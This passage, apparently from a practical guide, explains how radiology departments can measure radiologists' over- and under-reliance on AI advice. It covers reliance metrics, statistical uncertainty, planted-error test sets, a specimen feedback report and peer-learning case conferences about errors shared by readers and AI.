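| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians judged a source supportive, they switched to correct advice in 77% of cases and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice in 65%. The overall figures of about 64% don't show this. A department could split its own results in the same way, for example by whether the software displayed a heatmap or a high suspicion score.

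The citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have rated its sources more generously. The estimate of relative self-reliance is based on only 48 decisions, with a 95% interval from 51% to 78% before those decisions are split into groups. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% may have come from a second look at the question.

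### When the first read and the AI agree

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other four rows because a reader who gives the same answer as the AI at every step may be relying on the AI, on personal judgement or on both. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) likewise treat such cases as no evidence of reliance either way. If the reader's final answer differs from both the AI's answer and the reader's own first answer, it is hard to describe the change as following advice.

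The exclusion makes the measures cleaner, but it removes many shared errors. In the language-model study, 61 final answers were wrong when the AI was also wrong, and in 44 of these the physician had been wrong from the start. Some of the 44 may not strictly be shared errors, since the physician and the model could have chosen different wrong options. The AI's agreement may have reassured some of these physicians, but neither measure can detect this effect. Researchers would have to compare readers who see a confirming output with readers who take a second look without one.

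In image reading, a department also has to decide what counts as the same answer. A radiologist and the AI may both report a cancer but mark different places, or they may choose different wrong BI-RADS categories. If the radiologist then switches to the AI's wrong category, that is movement towards the AI, but it should be counted separately from relative self-reliance because the radiologist had no correct reading to give up.

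Published rates of over-reliance often mix these situations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, and another ten used the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. On the traditional view, the language-model study contains 61 cases of over-reliance, but the count falls to 17 if the first answer must have been correct.

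### Reporting without a first read

Many departments will have only the AI output and the final report. They can still count the four outcomes that Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*: the reader follows correct advice, follows wrong advice, overrules correct advice or overrules wrong advice. From these counts, a department can report how often a reader's final reading agreed with a wrong output and how often the reader overruled a correct one.

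Without the physicians' first answers, the language-model study would show only that they were wrong after 61 of 92 incorrect AI answers (66%) and after 67 of 644 correct ones (10%). Both figures are accurate, but the 66% could easily mislead a reader who received it as feedback, because most of those physicians had not answered correctly before seeing the AI's answer.

A department that doesn't know whether the AI was right can report only how often readers agreed with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of scans on which it detected a pulmonary embolism and in 97% of scans on which it didn't. They rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations,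 so a department should not present a high or low rate as evidence of good or bad practice.

Requiring a first read solves this problem but may change the behaviour the department wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to a first answer once they have recorded it. A radiologist who has committed to a reading may therefore resist the AI's advice more, whether it is right or wrong, than one who sees it from the start. The department should not compare results from one way of working with results from the other.

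### Twelve errors out of thirty

Even good records may contain too few AI errors to distinguish one reader from another. Suppose a radiologist reads 3,000 images a year and the AI is wrong on 4% of them, or 120. The department can verify the correct reading for a quarter of these, which leaves 30. The radiologist's final reading agreed with the wrong output in 12 of the 30, a rate of 40%. The median among colleagues is 27%.

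The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a rate from few cases. For a rate *p* in *n* cases, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 12 out of 30, the interval runs from about 25% to 58%. The peer median of 27% lies inside it, so the data do not show that this radiologist differs from colleagues. The true rate could be slightly below the median or more than twice as high. Among 20 readers with identical habits, about one would fall outside such an interval by chance.

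First reads could change the interpretation of the 40% rate. Suppose the radiologist's first read was wrong in ten of the 30 cases and stayed wrong in nine. Of the 20 correct first reads, the radiologist kept 17 and gave up three. Relative self-reliance is then 85%, with an interval from 64% to 95%. The 40% rate came mainly from images that this radiologist would have misread alone.

The interval is also reliable only if the verified cases resemble the unverified ones. They often don't, because a department is more likely to notice an open disagreement than an error shared by the radiologist and the AI. For example, the radiologist might have overruled the AI in 45 of the 120 cases and agreed with it in 75, while the department verified 18 of the disagreements and 12 of the agreements. The observed rate would still be 40%, but the true rate would be 62.5%, outside the interval. An analyst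 can correct for this by weighting each verified case by the number of cases it represents, which here is 6.25 for each agreement and 2.5 for each disagreement. This works only if the department knows how it chose the cases, as it does with a random sample.

Readers with few scans have no meaningful individual rejection rate. Among the radiologists in the embolism study, the quarter with the fewest scans had a median of seven each. The AI detected an embolism in about 11% of scans, so a typical radiologist in this group would have had one positive finding or none to accept or reject. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Part of that spread is probably chance, since a reader who rejects one of two positive findings has a rejection rate of 50%.

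### Adjusting for case mix

A reader may agree with wrong AI outputs at a high rate because of the mix of cases rather than how he or she uses the AI. Suppose that every radiologist in a department agrees with a wrong output in half of the cases with faint findings and a fifth of those with obvious findings. A radiologist with 20 faint cases and 10 obvious ones will agree with 12 wrong outputs out of 30, or 40%. A colleague who responds to the AI in the same way but has 10 faint cases and 20 obvious ones will agree with 9 out of 30, or 30%.

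The simplest correction is to calculate how many agreements a reader would have if they behaved like the average colleague on the same types of case, and compare this with the observed number. The expected and observed numbers are both 12 for the first radiologist and both nine for the second. This method estimates the rate for each type of case from the whole department's data, so it is more stable than calculating separate rates for each reader from a few images.

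Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment shows how much differences in first answers can affect final accuracy. The 258 participants worked in six groups with tasks of different kinds and complexity. When the AI was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% in one group to 72% in another. The groups' first answers had differed by almost as much, so this range doesn't show that wrong advice had badly misled some groups. Across all six groups, average accuracy was 47.3% before the wrong advice and 45.7% after it. The apparent effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Liu adjusted for the first answers.

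Separating cases by AI output also matters. In the embolism study, radiologists disagreed with the AI on 3.0% of emergency scans and 4.1% of others, a statistically significant gap. But when the AI had detected an embolism, the rates were close, at 15.9% and 17.2%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute the overall gap mainly to the mix of scans. A department that compared only overall disagreement rates would make its emergency radiologists look more compliant than they are.

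Suitable variables for adjustment include the type of finding, how hard it is to see, the setting and the software version. The reader's confidence in the first read is less suitable. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 participants gave 206 first answers that differed from the AI's. Higher confidence was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). Low confidence may reflect a difficult image, but it may also be the reason a reader defers too easily, so adjusting for it could hide the habit that the department hopes to find. It makes more sense to show confidence beside the result, so that the reader can see whether most switches came from uncertain first reads.

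### Pooling over time and across readers

If the radiologist with 12 agreements out of 30 had the same result the next year, the total would be 24 out of 60. The rate would still be 40%, but the interval would narrow to between 29% and 53%, just excluding the peer median of 27%. The two years together would therefore support the conclusion that this radiologist's rate is above the median, which one year of data can't do.

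A two-year average may not match any reader's current practice. In the embolism study, readers rejected positive AI findings less than half as often in the second year as in the first, so combining the years would give a figure between the two. Software updates cause a similar problem, since a new version may make different errors. A department can use a rolling two-year window while the software is stable and start a new series after a major update, though the new series will have wide uncertainty intervals at first.

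A statistical model can also pull each reader's rate towards the department's average, most strongly for readers with few cases. If the average were 27% and the model gave it the weight of 30 additional cases, the radiologist's 40% would become about 34%. This helps avoid mistaking a run of bad luck for a habit, and extreme rates tend to be less extreme the following year. But a low-volume reader with a real problem will look almost average, so assessing that reader requires a different source of evidence.

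### Planted-error test sets

A department can assemble a set of cases with known answers and make some of the AI outputs wrong on purpose, so it doesn't have to wait for errors to occur. Each reader records a first reading, sees the AI output, and then gives a final reading. Everyone reads the same images with the same errors, so differences in case mix don't affect comparisons between readers. The department can then calculate both reliance measures, even for readers who would meet only a few verified AI errors in a year.

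Such a set needs far more AI errors than ordinary practice contains. Suppose a reader is right on 80% of first reads and the department wants to measure that reader's relative self-reliance to within about 15 percentage points. It needs roughly 43 cases in which the reader is right and the AI is wrong, so the set must include about 54 wrong outputs. If the AI is wrong on 30% of the images, the set needs 180 images. The reader's first read would be wrong on about 25 of the 126 images with correct outputs, and those cases would be used to calculate relative AI reliance. With an AI error rate of 4%, a set of 180 images would contain only about seven wrong outputs.

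Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used a set of this kind with 51 high-school students, who looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The researchers chose the images so that a real model, with its output unaltered, was wrong on 15 of them. They reasoned that participants would have little opportunity to over-rely on a nearly perfect assistant and would probably reject a very poor one. The students had no medical training, so their results cannot predict how radiologists would behave. The study is more useful as a warning about the answers in a test set.

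The researchers first scored the students against labels from the same public database that had supplied the model's training labels. By those labels, AI assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images independently and settled their disagreements in a meeting. They judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. How the researchers handled the indeterminate images also affected whether the students appeared to over-rely on the AI.

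When the official answer and the AI miss the same disease, the test rewards over-reliance, because a reader who sees the disease loses a point and a reader who agrees with the AI gains one. The panel found osteoarthritis in five of the 25 knees that the database labelled normal. The panel may also have been wrong, since its members' independent yes-or-no judgements agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.38). A department can reduce the problem by choosing cases with a biopsy or long follow-up and dropping those that reviewers cannot settle, but this also removes many of the difficult images on which physicians most often turn to the AI.

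Artificial conditions also affect the readers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices and seven simulated the AI. A department can use its own physicians and software, but the test will still have a high rate of AI errors. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on a highly capable AI and under-relied on a weaker one, which supports the concern that a test with many AI errors will understate over-reliance.

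People can adapt to a run of errors within minutes. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 decisions. Participants' final moves were good 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the change. This fell to 21% in the next five decisions, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get similarly worse. A reader's score on a planted-error set may therefore depend on where the errors fall. A department can begin with a run of correct outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did, spread the errors through the rest of the set, and compare how readers handle the early and late errors.

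The department must also decide how much to tell readers beforehand. Chanda and colleagues did not mention in their invitations that some of the model's answers were wrong. A warning would probably make readers more suspicious than they are in the clinic, but giving no warning could damage trust, which the programme depends on. As a compromise, the department could announce that it runs such tests and that they contain AI errors, without revealing how many or where, and show every reader the altered outputs afterwards.

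## Writing and delivering the comparative report

Once a department has measured how each reader uses AI advice, it can share the results with the readers. Comparative feedback shows a reader's results alongside those of peers or the AI, or against a benchmark.

Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna proposed performance benchmarking combined with continuous feedback as a remedy for automation bias in *Automation Bias in Breast AI*, an editorial accompanying Dratsch's experiment with 27 radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) lists it as one of his four strategies, along with continuous training, transparent and validated algorithms, and AI that runs in the background to sort cases. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* quotes him urging caution about using AI "without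 proper training and knowledge of its reliability". Dratsch's experiment did not test feedback, so the proposal was an expert's suggestion.

No department appears to have published results from giving its readers individual reports on how they use AI. The nearest existing service is Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). It shows hospitals how often AI results and radiology reports agree, compares those rates with rates at similar facilities, and can filter them by clinician. But according to ACR, the registry checks the AI against labels that a language model extracts from the radiology report. An error that appears in both the AI result and the report would therefore count as agreement.

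Other published work monitors the software rather than the physicians. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms of its own. In Moscow, 33 users of a mammography system sent 8,406 responses saying whether they agreed with it, and this feedback helped to improve the software (*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*). Researchers have, however, shown a feedback page to readers of prostate MRI, in an experiment that a later section covers.

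Individual reports that do not cover AI are well established in breast screening. BreastScreen Australia gives each radiologist a report every three months with the number of mammograms read, the recall rate, and the cancers found and missed, according to an interviewee in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*. British screening readers must take the 60-examination PERFORMS test, which shows each reader's results beside everyone else's, AuntMinnie reports. A department could add AI advice to either format but would have to take most of its evidence on design from other areas of medicine.

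### How much feedback usually achieves

Most of that evidence is in Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised studies. In the 177 that allowed a comparison between feedback and no feedback, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had followed a guideline in 60% of cases, that would bring them to about 66%. The median improvement was smaller, at 2.7 points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no gain or a decline.

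Professionals who started at a lower level improved more. Effects were also larger when feedback came with other help, and 56% of the study arms included clinician education. A department that sends out figures without teaching or discussion will probably see a smaller effect than the average.

The trials are only indirect evidence about reading images with AI. The reviewers' searches ended in June 2020, and 47% of the studies concerned prescribing and 35% test ordering. *Identifying behaviour change techniques in 287 randomized controlled trials* (Crawshaw, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly the same set and found only 11 trials that targeted diagnosis. A doctor who learns that colleagues prescribe fewer antibiotics can decide to do the same, but a radiologist cannot see more nodules just by deciding to. When choosing whether to abandon a first read, the radiologist also does not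 know that the AI is wrong. It may therefore be harder for feedback to make readers more accurate than to make them check the AI's advice more carefully.

The evidence that feedback works is stronger than the evidence about which features make it effective. The Cochrane review mostly used meta-regression to study these features, comparing trials whose feedback had a feature with trials whose feedback lacked it. Those trials also differed in topic, setting and recipients, so when trials with a feature showed a larger effect, the feature may not have caused it.

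### Whose results, and compared with what

Feedback on an individual's own practice had larger effects than feedback on a team's. Individual feedback is also preferable here because a team average would not show if one reader accepted too much wrong advice and another rejected too much right advice.

Team results are more useful to the people who manage the software. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, the radiologist Hugh Harvey said that if all of a department's radiologists consistently disagree with the AI, the department has an AI problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist (Carey (2026), in *ECR*). That radiologist may also be the only one who is right, so the department has to check the cases against a reference standard before drawing a conclusion.

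The Cochrane results give little support for comparing physicians with the average of all colleagues, the obvious comparator. In the meta-regression, this comparison had no significant effect, while comparison with top performers or a benchmark was associated with larger effects. However, trials that directly compared feedback with and without peer results favoured including them. These findings are compatible, since some kinds of peer comparison may work better than others and a non-significant result does not prove that comparison with the average is ineffective.

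Comparing physicians with the average gives at most about half of them a reason to improve. Yet *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback* (Gude, Brown and colleagues, 2019) found that 42% of the trials with peer benchmarks used the mean. It describes one randomised trial in which comparison with the top 10% of peers worked better than comparison with the mean, and another in which identifying the top performers made no difference. In interview studies, some low performers dismissed a very high benchmark as unachievable.

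A high benchmark can also lead people to overcorrect. Gude and colleagues mention a project on risky prescribing in nursing homes. Its designers chose the top quarter as the benchmark because they feared that the top 10% would lead doctors to stop drugs that patients needed. Similarly, a reader who tries to match the colleague least swayed by wrong AI advice could begin to reject correct advice. The top quarter is also more practical in a small department, since the top 10% of 16 readers is one or two people, whom everyone may recognise.

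The department should use the same top readers to set the benchmarks for both kinds of error. If it picked the best readers separately for each measure, a radiologist who ignores the AI would help set one benchmark and a radiologist who accepts everything would help set the other. Other readers would then be trying to match two incompatible habits.

One solution is to add each reader's two error rates and choose the quarter with the lowest totals. This treats the two errors as equally serious, so a department that considers missed cancers worse than unnecessary scans may want to give them more weight. Some of the chosen readers will have scored well by luck. To limit the effect of luck on the benchmark, the department can choose readers by their results on half of the test images and calculate the benchmark from their results on the other half.

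If a defensible explicit target exists, it is easier to understand than a benchmark. Bonmyong Lee of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues emailed 38 breast radiologists a quarterly report card on their use of BI-RADS 3, the category for findings that are probably benign. The recommended rate was below 12%, and each radiologist saw the site's and hospital's rates but no colleague's individual rate. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2025) reports that over 17 months, use of the category fell among those who had started above the group's median and did not change significantly among the others. The team compared early with late periods, so part of the fall may have occurred because extreme rates tend to move towards the average. There is no comparable agreed limit for accepting wrong AI advice.

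Naming colleagues beside their results may increase competition, but Gude and colleagues' review found interview studies in which professionals considered this threatening and preferred anonymous data. Gude and colleagues also recommend including the reader's own past results, but not as the only comparison, because an improving trend does not show what level to aim for.

### Two kinds of error, with cases

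The report should show how often the physician accepted wrong advice alongside how often they rejected correct advice. These rates are the complements of relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, respectively, so lower is better for both.

A study in Singapore shows what the first measure would leave out. Consultants and a mammography AI differed on 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 of these, including 157 in which the consultant had missed a cancer, and the consultant was right in 145 (*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*). Telling these consultants to trust themselves whenever they disagreed with the AI would have preserved more errors than it prevented. Radiologists were right far more often when they disagreed with software that looked for fractures in children with brittle bones. When most of them disagreed with it, they were right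 in 76 of 86 instances (*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*). Physicians therefore need figures for the software they use.

Two measures are probably enough for the first page. A short page helps readers find the main result quickly, though the Cochrane reviewers found no significant link between the number of measures and the effect of the feedback. Further detail can be available on request. In *How to Make Feedback More Effective?*, Webster, Patel and colleagues (2016) interviewed eleven endoscopists about a draft report with nine colonoscopy measures. A radiology department could show its draft to a few readers in the same way.

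Readers cannot learn from a percentage alone what to look for on the next image. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that they learned from experience which findings the software often got wrong and rechecked those more carefully. Including cases in the report could speed up this learning, particularly for errors that readers never discovered themselves. An Australian system of mammography test sets already works partly like this, showing readers the true location of each cancer and how their scores compare with those of other radiologists (*Radiologist Self-training*).

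The best number of cases is unknown. Two seems a reasonable minimum, one in which the reader accepted wrong advice and one in which they rejected correct advice. Direct trials in the Cochrane review favoured feedback that helps people identify and act on the most important clinical items, which is an argument against attaching 20 cases and leaving the reader to sort them. The reader should also be able to challenge a case. *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, a theory based on interview studies, suggests that feedback may work better if it includes patient lists and lets recipients exclude inappropriate patients.

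### Delivery, timing and the action

Feedback had larger effects in trials that involved a local champion whom the recipient already knew, and in those that delivered it interactively rather than only through a document or lecture. According to CP-FIT, this is because recipients are more likely to believe someone whose knowledge and skill they respect. A radiologist who reads the same kind of image with the same software is probably the best choice. A signature from a senior official may not have the same effect. In a trial of asthma prescribing in 233 British practices, three lead clinicians of the health board signed the reports (*Feedback of actionable individual patient prescription data to improve asthma prescribing*), but many recipients may never have worked with them.

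Carey reports that some radiologists at the March 2026 congress feared that others might use a disagreement with AI against them. Before the first report goes out, the department should say who will see it and whether it can affect pay or promotion. Both answers depend partly on what legal protection such records have.

The trials do not establish how long the feedback conversation should last. Sykes, Rosenberg-Yunger and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions*, reviewed 104 trials that helped recipients respond to feedback. The help ranged from 15 to 1,800 minutes and from one to 42 sessions. Only 46 trials described any attempt to explore the reasons for recipients' performance. Exploring those reasons is essential for AI-assisted reading, because the most useful advice depends on why the reader switched to the AI's incorrect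 answer.

In the Cochrane review, trials that delivered feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than those that delivered it once, although the 2012 edition had suggested the opposite. Researchers may have chosen repeated feedback for habits that were harder to change, or recipients may have stopped paying attention to later reports. Neither explanation is established, and a single report cannot show whether the recipient improved.

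For AI advice, a monthly figure would mostly reflect chance because verified errors are so rare. Programmes could sensibly discuss an important case within days or weeks of finding it, and send the comparative figures once or twice a year, after each planted-error test. A reader whose results have been close to the benchmark twice in a row could receive the figures less often.

Finally, the report should recommend a specific action. Of 62 earlier studies that *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* analysed, 61% gave recipients neither an explicit goal nor an action plan. In the Cochrane meta-regression, action plans were associated with larger effects, but having the recipient help to write the plan made no significant difference. Gude and colleagues warn that people who set their own targets may choose ones that are too easy or impossible. The colleague who delivers the report can therefore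 propose an action and adjust it with the recipient. The action has to be something the recipient controls, such as looking again with the AI output hidden during the next reading, rather than an outcome such as missing fewer nodules.

### Specimen report for an invented reader

In this example, 16 radiologists read chest X-rays with software that marks possible lung nodules. Each took a planted-error test of 180 X-rays, 54 of them with wrong AI output, and recorded a first read for each X-ray. The figures in the table come from this test, and the two cases come from ordinary work.

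**Reading chest X-rays with AI: Dr Ellis, January to June 2026**

In the test, when the AI showed nothing where you had correctly marked a nodule, you often removed your mark. You used the AI's correct advice about as well as the top quarter of readers.

| Lower is better | Your result | 95% interval | Top quarter of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, when your first read was right | 15 of 43 (35%) | 22% to 50% | 16% |
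| Right advice rejected, when your first read was wrong | 8 of 25 (32%) | 17% to 52% | 26% |

The gap in the first row is probably real, although it comes from only 43 images. The gap in the second row could easily be chance. In 12 of the 15 cases in the first row, you had marked a nodule and then removed it. On another 11 images with wrong AI output, your first read was also wrong, and you can review those images in your test folder. The test contained far more AI errors than you meet at work, so these percentages don't measure how often you make errors with patients. This was the first test, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

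The software at this hospital did not mark 14 of the 60 nodules that a later CT confirmed (23%, interval 14% to 35%). Nine of the 14 lay behind the heart or a rib.

In case 1, you accepted wrong advice from the AI. On 3 February, you marked a 9-millimetre nodule behind the right first rib. The AI did not mark it, and you removed the finding from the report. A CT seven weeks later confirmed the nodule.

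*Case 2: right advice rejected.* On 19 April, you marked nothing. The AI marked a spot behind the heart, which you dismissed as a blood vessel. A CT in May showed a 12-millimetre nodule there.

You agreed with Dr Osei on 14 July that before you remove a nodule finding because the AI has not marked it, you will hide the AI output, look again, and write down what else the shadow could be. If you cannot name anything, you will keep the finding or ask a colleague. Dr Osei will review your results with you after the January test and will also count the follow-up CTs you recommend, in case this leads to many unnecessary scans.

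If you think a case is unfair or a reference answer is wrong, you can tell Dr Osei, who will ask another radiologist to review it and will correct the figures if necessary.

### A poor version of the same report

A department that had only its software logs might send Dr Ellis this email instead:

> Your reports agreed with the AI on 96% of chest X-rays. The department average is 93%. You rank 14th out of 16 for independent judgement. Please rely less on the AI.

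The email does not give the share of cases in which the AI was right, so Dr Ellis cannot tell whether 96% is good or bad. The same problem affects figures on accepted suggestions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of an AI's suggestions, but those rates do not show which of them used it best.

The rank makes a difference of three percentage points look important without giving an interval or allowing for the kinds of X-ray each radiologist reads. Calling it a rank for "independent judgement" also implies that Dr Ellis defers to the software, and the logs cannot show that without a first read.

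The instruction could do harm. In the test, Dr Ellis rejected about a third of the correct advice that would have fixed an error, and someone trying to rely less on the AI in general might reject more. The email also doesn't mention that Dr Ellis's main difficulty was with nodules the software had left unmarked. Dr Ellis could follow the instruction by dismissing more of the software's marks and still keep deleting those nodules.

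## Running case conferences on shared errors

Dr Ellis's report described two errors that only Dr Ellis saw, although colleagues might well have made the same ones. A department can share such cases at a conference, where radiologists look at selected images together and discuss how someone could have misread them. Many departments already do this for ordinary errors and call it peer learning. Peer learning has been replacing an older system in which radiologists scored one another's reports.

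### From scores to peer learning

According to the American College of Radiology's *Peer Learning FAQs*, the college developed scored peer review in 2000 in response to an Institute of Medicine report on medical error. In its RADPEER programme, a radiologist who opens a patient's earlier scan for comparison also scores the earlier report, on a scale that starts at 1 for agreement. *Quality care and safety know no borders* supports this scoring because the public, insurers and government want documented evidence that radiologists are competent, and because radiologists can compare their scores confidentially with those of their peers.

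At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, 99% of the scores were 1s. In Orenstein's *Peerless Review*, Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of quality there, explains that radiologists could skip any case, and many skipped those that were hard or contained a mistake. They also knew whose report they were scoring, and colleagues who received anything other than a 1 worried about who would see it. Such scores cannot show which radiologists read carefully. Even honest scores can be unreliable, because a single reviewer often disagrees with a correct reading, as happened in the simulation by Äijö and colleagues.

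In peer learning, radiologists submit cases they think colleagues can learn from, including "great calls" in which someone spotted a difficult finding, and nobody scores the original reader. After Lahey switched to peer learning, its radiologists reported 488 discrepancies in ten months, compared with 64 in ten months under RADPEER. The increase suggests that they became more willing to report errors, but it isn't evidence that they made fewer.

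The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved peer learning as a second route to accreditation in 2021, according to its *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*. The ACR requires departments that choose this route to find cases through routine work, conferences or incident reports rather than at random, to set targets for participation, and to keep the content out of individual performance evaluations. RSNA's *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe* reports that 53% of the 1,000 or more members who answered an ACR survey use peer learning. In Britain, 97% of hospitals hold similar conferences, called Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs).

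Peer learning doesn't assess whether a particular radiologist is safe. *Peer learning on a shoe string* (Haas, Mogel and Attaya, 2020) describes a group of 24 radiologists in California who, for this reason, kept graded review alongside it. A committee of six went on grading a random 2% of cases and referred serious errors to the chief of radiology. The radiologists also met by video over lunch once a month to show each other cases, without names, scores or records. These meetings cost about $3,300 a year, not counting the radiologists' time. But nobody told the original readers that their cases would be shown, so a radiologist who missed the meeting might never learn of the error.

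A department that follows this model for AI-assisted reading would use the conference only for learning and leave measurement to its audits and individual reports. A coordinator would have to add cases found through the department's own searches, since voluntary submissions will contain few shared errors.

### The emergency radiology programme

*Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022) describes a programme in an academic emergency division, where radiologists found many of their cases by comparing new scans with earlier ones. They discussed 5 to 15 cases at each video conference. Of the selected cases, 46% were perception errors, in which the reader did not notice an abnormality, 17% were great calls, and 15% concerned possible improvements to the department's processes.

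The division surveyed its radiologists about their learning and performance at the start and six months later, and the scores improved. All participants preferred peer learning to peer review. The division also reported better error detection, which here means that the programme found more errors to discuss.

A survey cannot show whether the radiologists missed fewer abnormalities afterwards. Radiologists may enjoy a conference and feel that they are learning from it without reading images any differently. Those who make perception errors also cannot easily judge their own progress, because they do not know what they are still missing. Opinions could have improved because a new system had become familiar, and there was no comparison group to test this. In the California practice, only 10 of 22 radiologists answered the survey, all of whom had attended at least one conference. Radiologists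 who thought the conferences were a waste of time had probably stopped attending.

### Conferences about AI errors

No department appears to have published results from a conference devoted to errors that physicians share with AI, but professional guidance has begun to call for something similar. The Royal College of Radiologists advises British departments, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), to discuss AI errors at their REALMs and at clinical governance meetings. The College's *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives AI cases their own place on the agenda. It also proposes a framework, REALM(AI), through which departments would send cases of human–AI interaction to a national learning platform.

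In 2025 the American College of Radiology published a proposal, contributed to by medical student Alexandra Hodder, for teaching from AI mistakes. Residents would review cases in which the hospital's AI had flagged a haemorrhage, say whether they agreed, and explain why. Hospitals could also build libraries of AI errors. The proposal is an opinion piece, and its main example is a radiologist who correctly recognises that the AI is wrong. Reviewing only flagged scans could teach residents to reject false alarms, but it would not show them haemorrhages that the AI had missed.

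Published cases can help a department start a library of AI errors. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) shows chest X-rays taken up to six years before a lung cancer diagnosis, with the original report's conclusion and the output of a commercial AI system. In most cases, the software marked a cancer that the radiologist had not reported. Others show false alarms caused by nipples, the edge of a shoulder blade, or blood vessels seen end-on.

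In one case, a 71-year-old woman had a chest X-ray for breathlessness, then a second because the first had cut off the bases of her lungs. The radiologist reported both as normal. The software found nothing on the first image but marked a nodule on the second. Ten months later, a CT scan showed a mass beside the right lung root, which proved to be advanced cancer. The radiologist and the software had agreed that the first image was normal, although the patient may already have had cancer. The software could not have influenced the radiologist because researchers ran it years later, so a presenter should not use the case as an example of over-reliance. The presenter should use it to discuss the first image, on which the tumour may not have been visible.

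### From submission to follow-up

The patient's care comes before the conference. Whoever finds the error arranges a correction to the report and makes sure the referring doctor knows. In Britain, staff also have to consider the duty of candour, a legal obligation to be open with patients. Under the draft REALM standards, submitting a case for discussion does not fulfil any of these responsibilities.

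The number of cases expected from each radiologist varies. It is at least one a year, with suggested learning points, in the British draft, one or two a month at the University of Toronto, and one a month in the basic version of the ACR's *Peer Learning Sample Policies*. The submission form should be short, since long ones discourage submissions. For a shared error, the coordinator can add the reference standard and the department's record of the reading.

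The conference lead then selects cases. David Larson, who ran conferences at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, told Orenstein that he could cover up to 30 cases in an hour, because a missed fracture needs little discussion. A shared error takes longer if participants read the image before learning what happened. At ten minutes each, four cases would fit in the 45 minutes of discussion that the British draft recommends. A sensible selection might be two shared errors, one case in which the reader rightly overruled the AI, and one in which both were right, so that participants do not expect an error every time.

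Next, the lead removes the names of the patient and the reader. Automatic tools can leave a report embedded in the image file, so someone has to check for one. The lead also needs to remove dates and times, since colleagues may remember who was on duty. The draft standards suggest telling the original reader in advance that the case will appear, and they forbid recording the meeting.

In the discussion, Larson's approach was to ask how a good radiologist could have made the wrong call and what might prevent others from making it. The chair stops any speculation about whose case it was. Before moving on, the group decides what should change, and the lead assigns each action to a named person with a deadline. The next conference can begin with a brief report on whether those actions were completed.

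### Showing the image before the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on its effect in court. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves and are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it. Radiologists in a conference are similarly hard to persuade if the presenter begins by announcing a missed cancer.

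For a shared error, the presenter could reveal the evidence in this order:

1. Show the image, the patient's history and any earlier images that the reader had, without the AI output, the report or the outcome. Each participant privately enters a finding, its location and a recommendation.
2. Show the AI output exactly as it appeared to the reader. Participants enter a second reading.
3. Show the reader's independent first read, if the department recorded one, and the final report.
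4. Show the totals from both votes, then the biopsy, later scan or other outcome.

Participants submit their answers before they learn the correct one, so the group cannot later exaggerate how obvious the finding was. The polling software should keep only the totals, because storing individual answers would turn the conference into a test.

The reader's recorded first read shows whether the reader switched to the AI's answer or made the same mistake independently. Colleagues' first vote at the conference gives a rough idea of how difficult the image was, and their second vote shows whether the AI output can change the minds of people who read the same image. If no first read was recorded, the votes show what colleagues did but not what the original reader was thinking.

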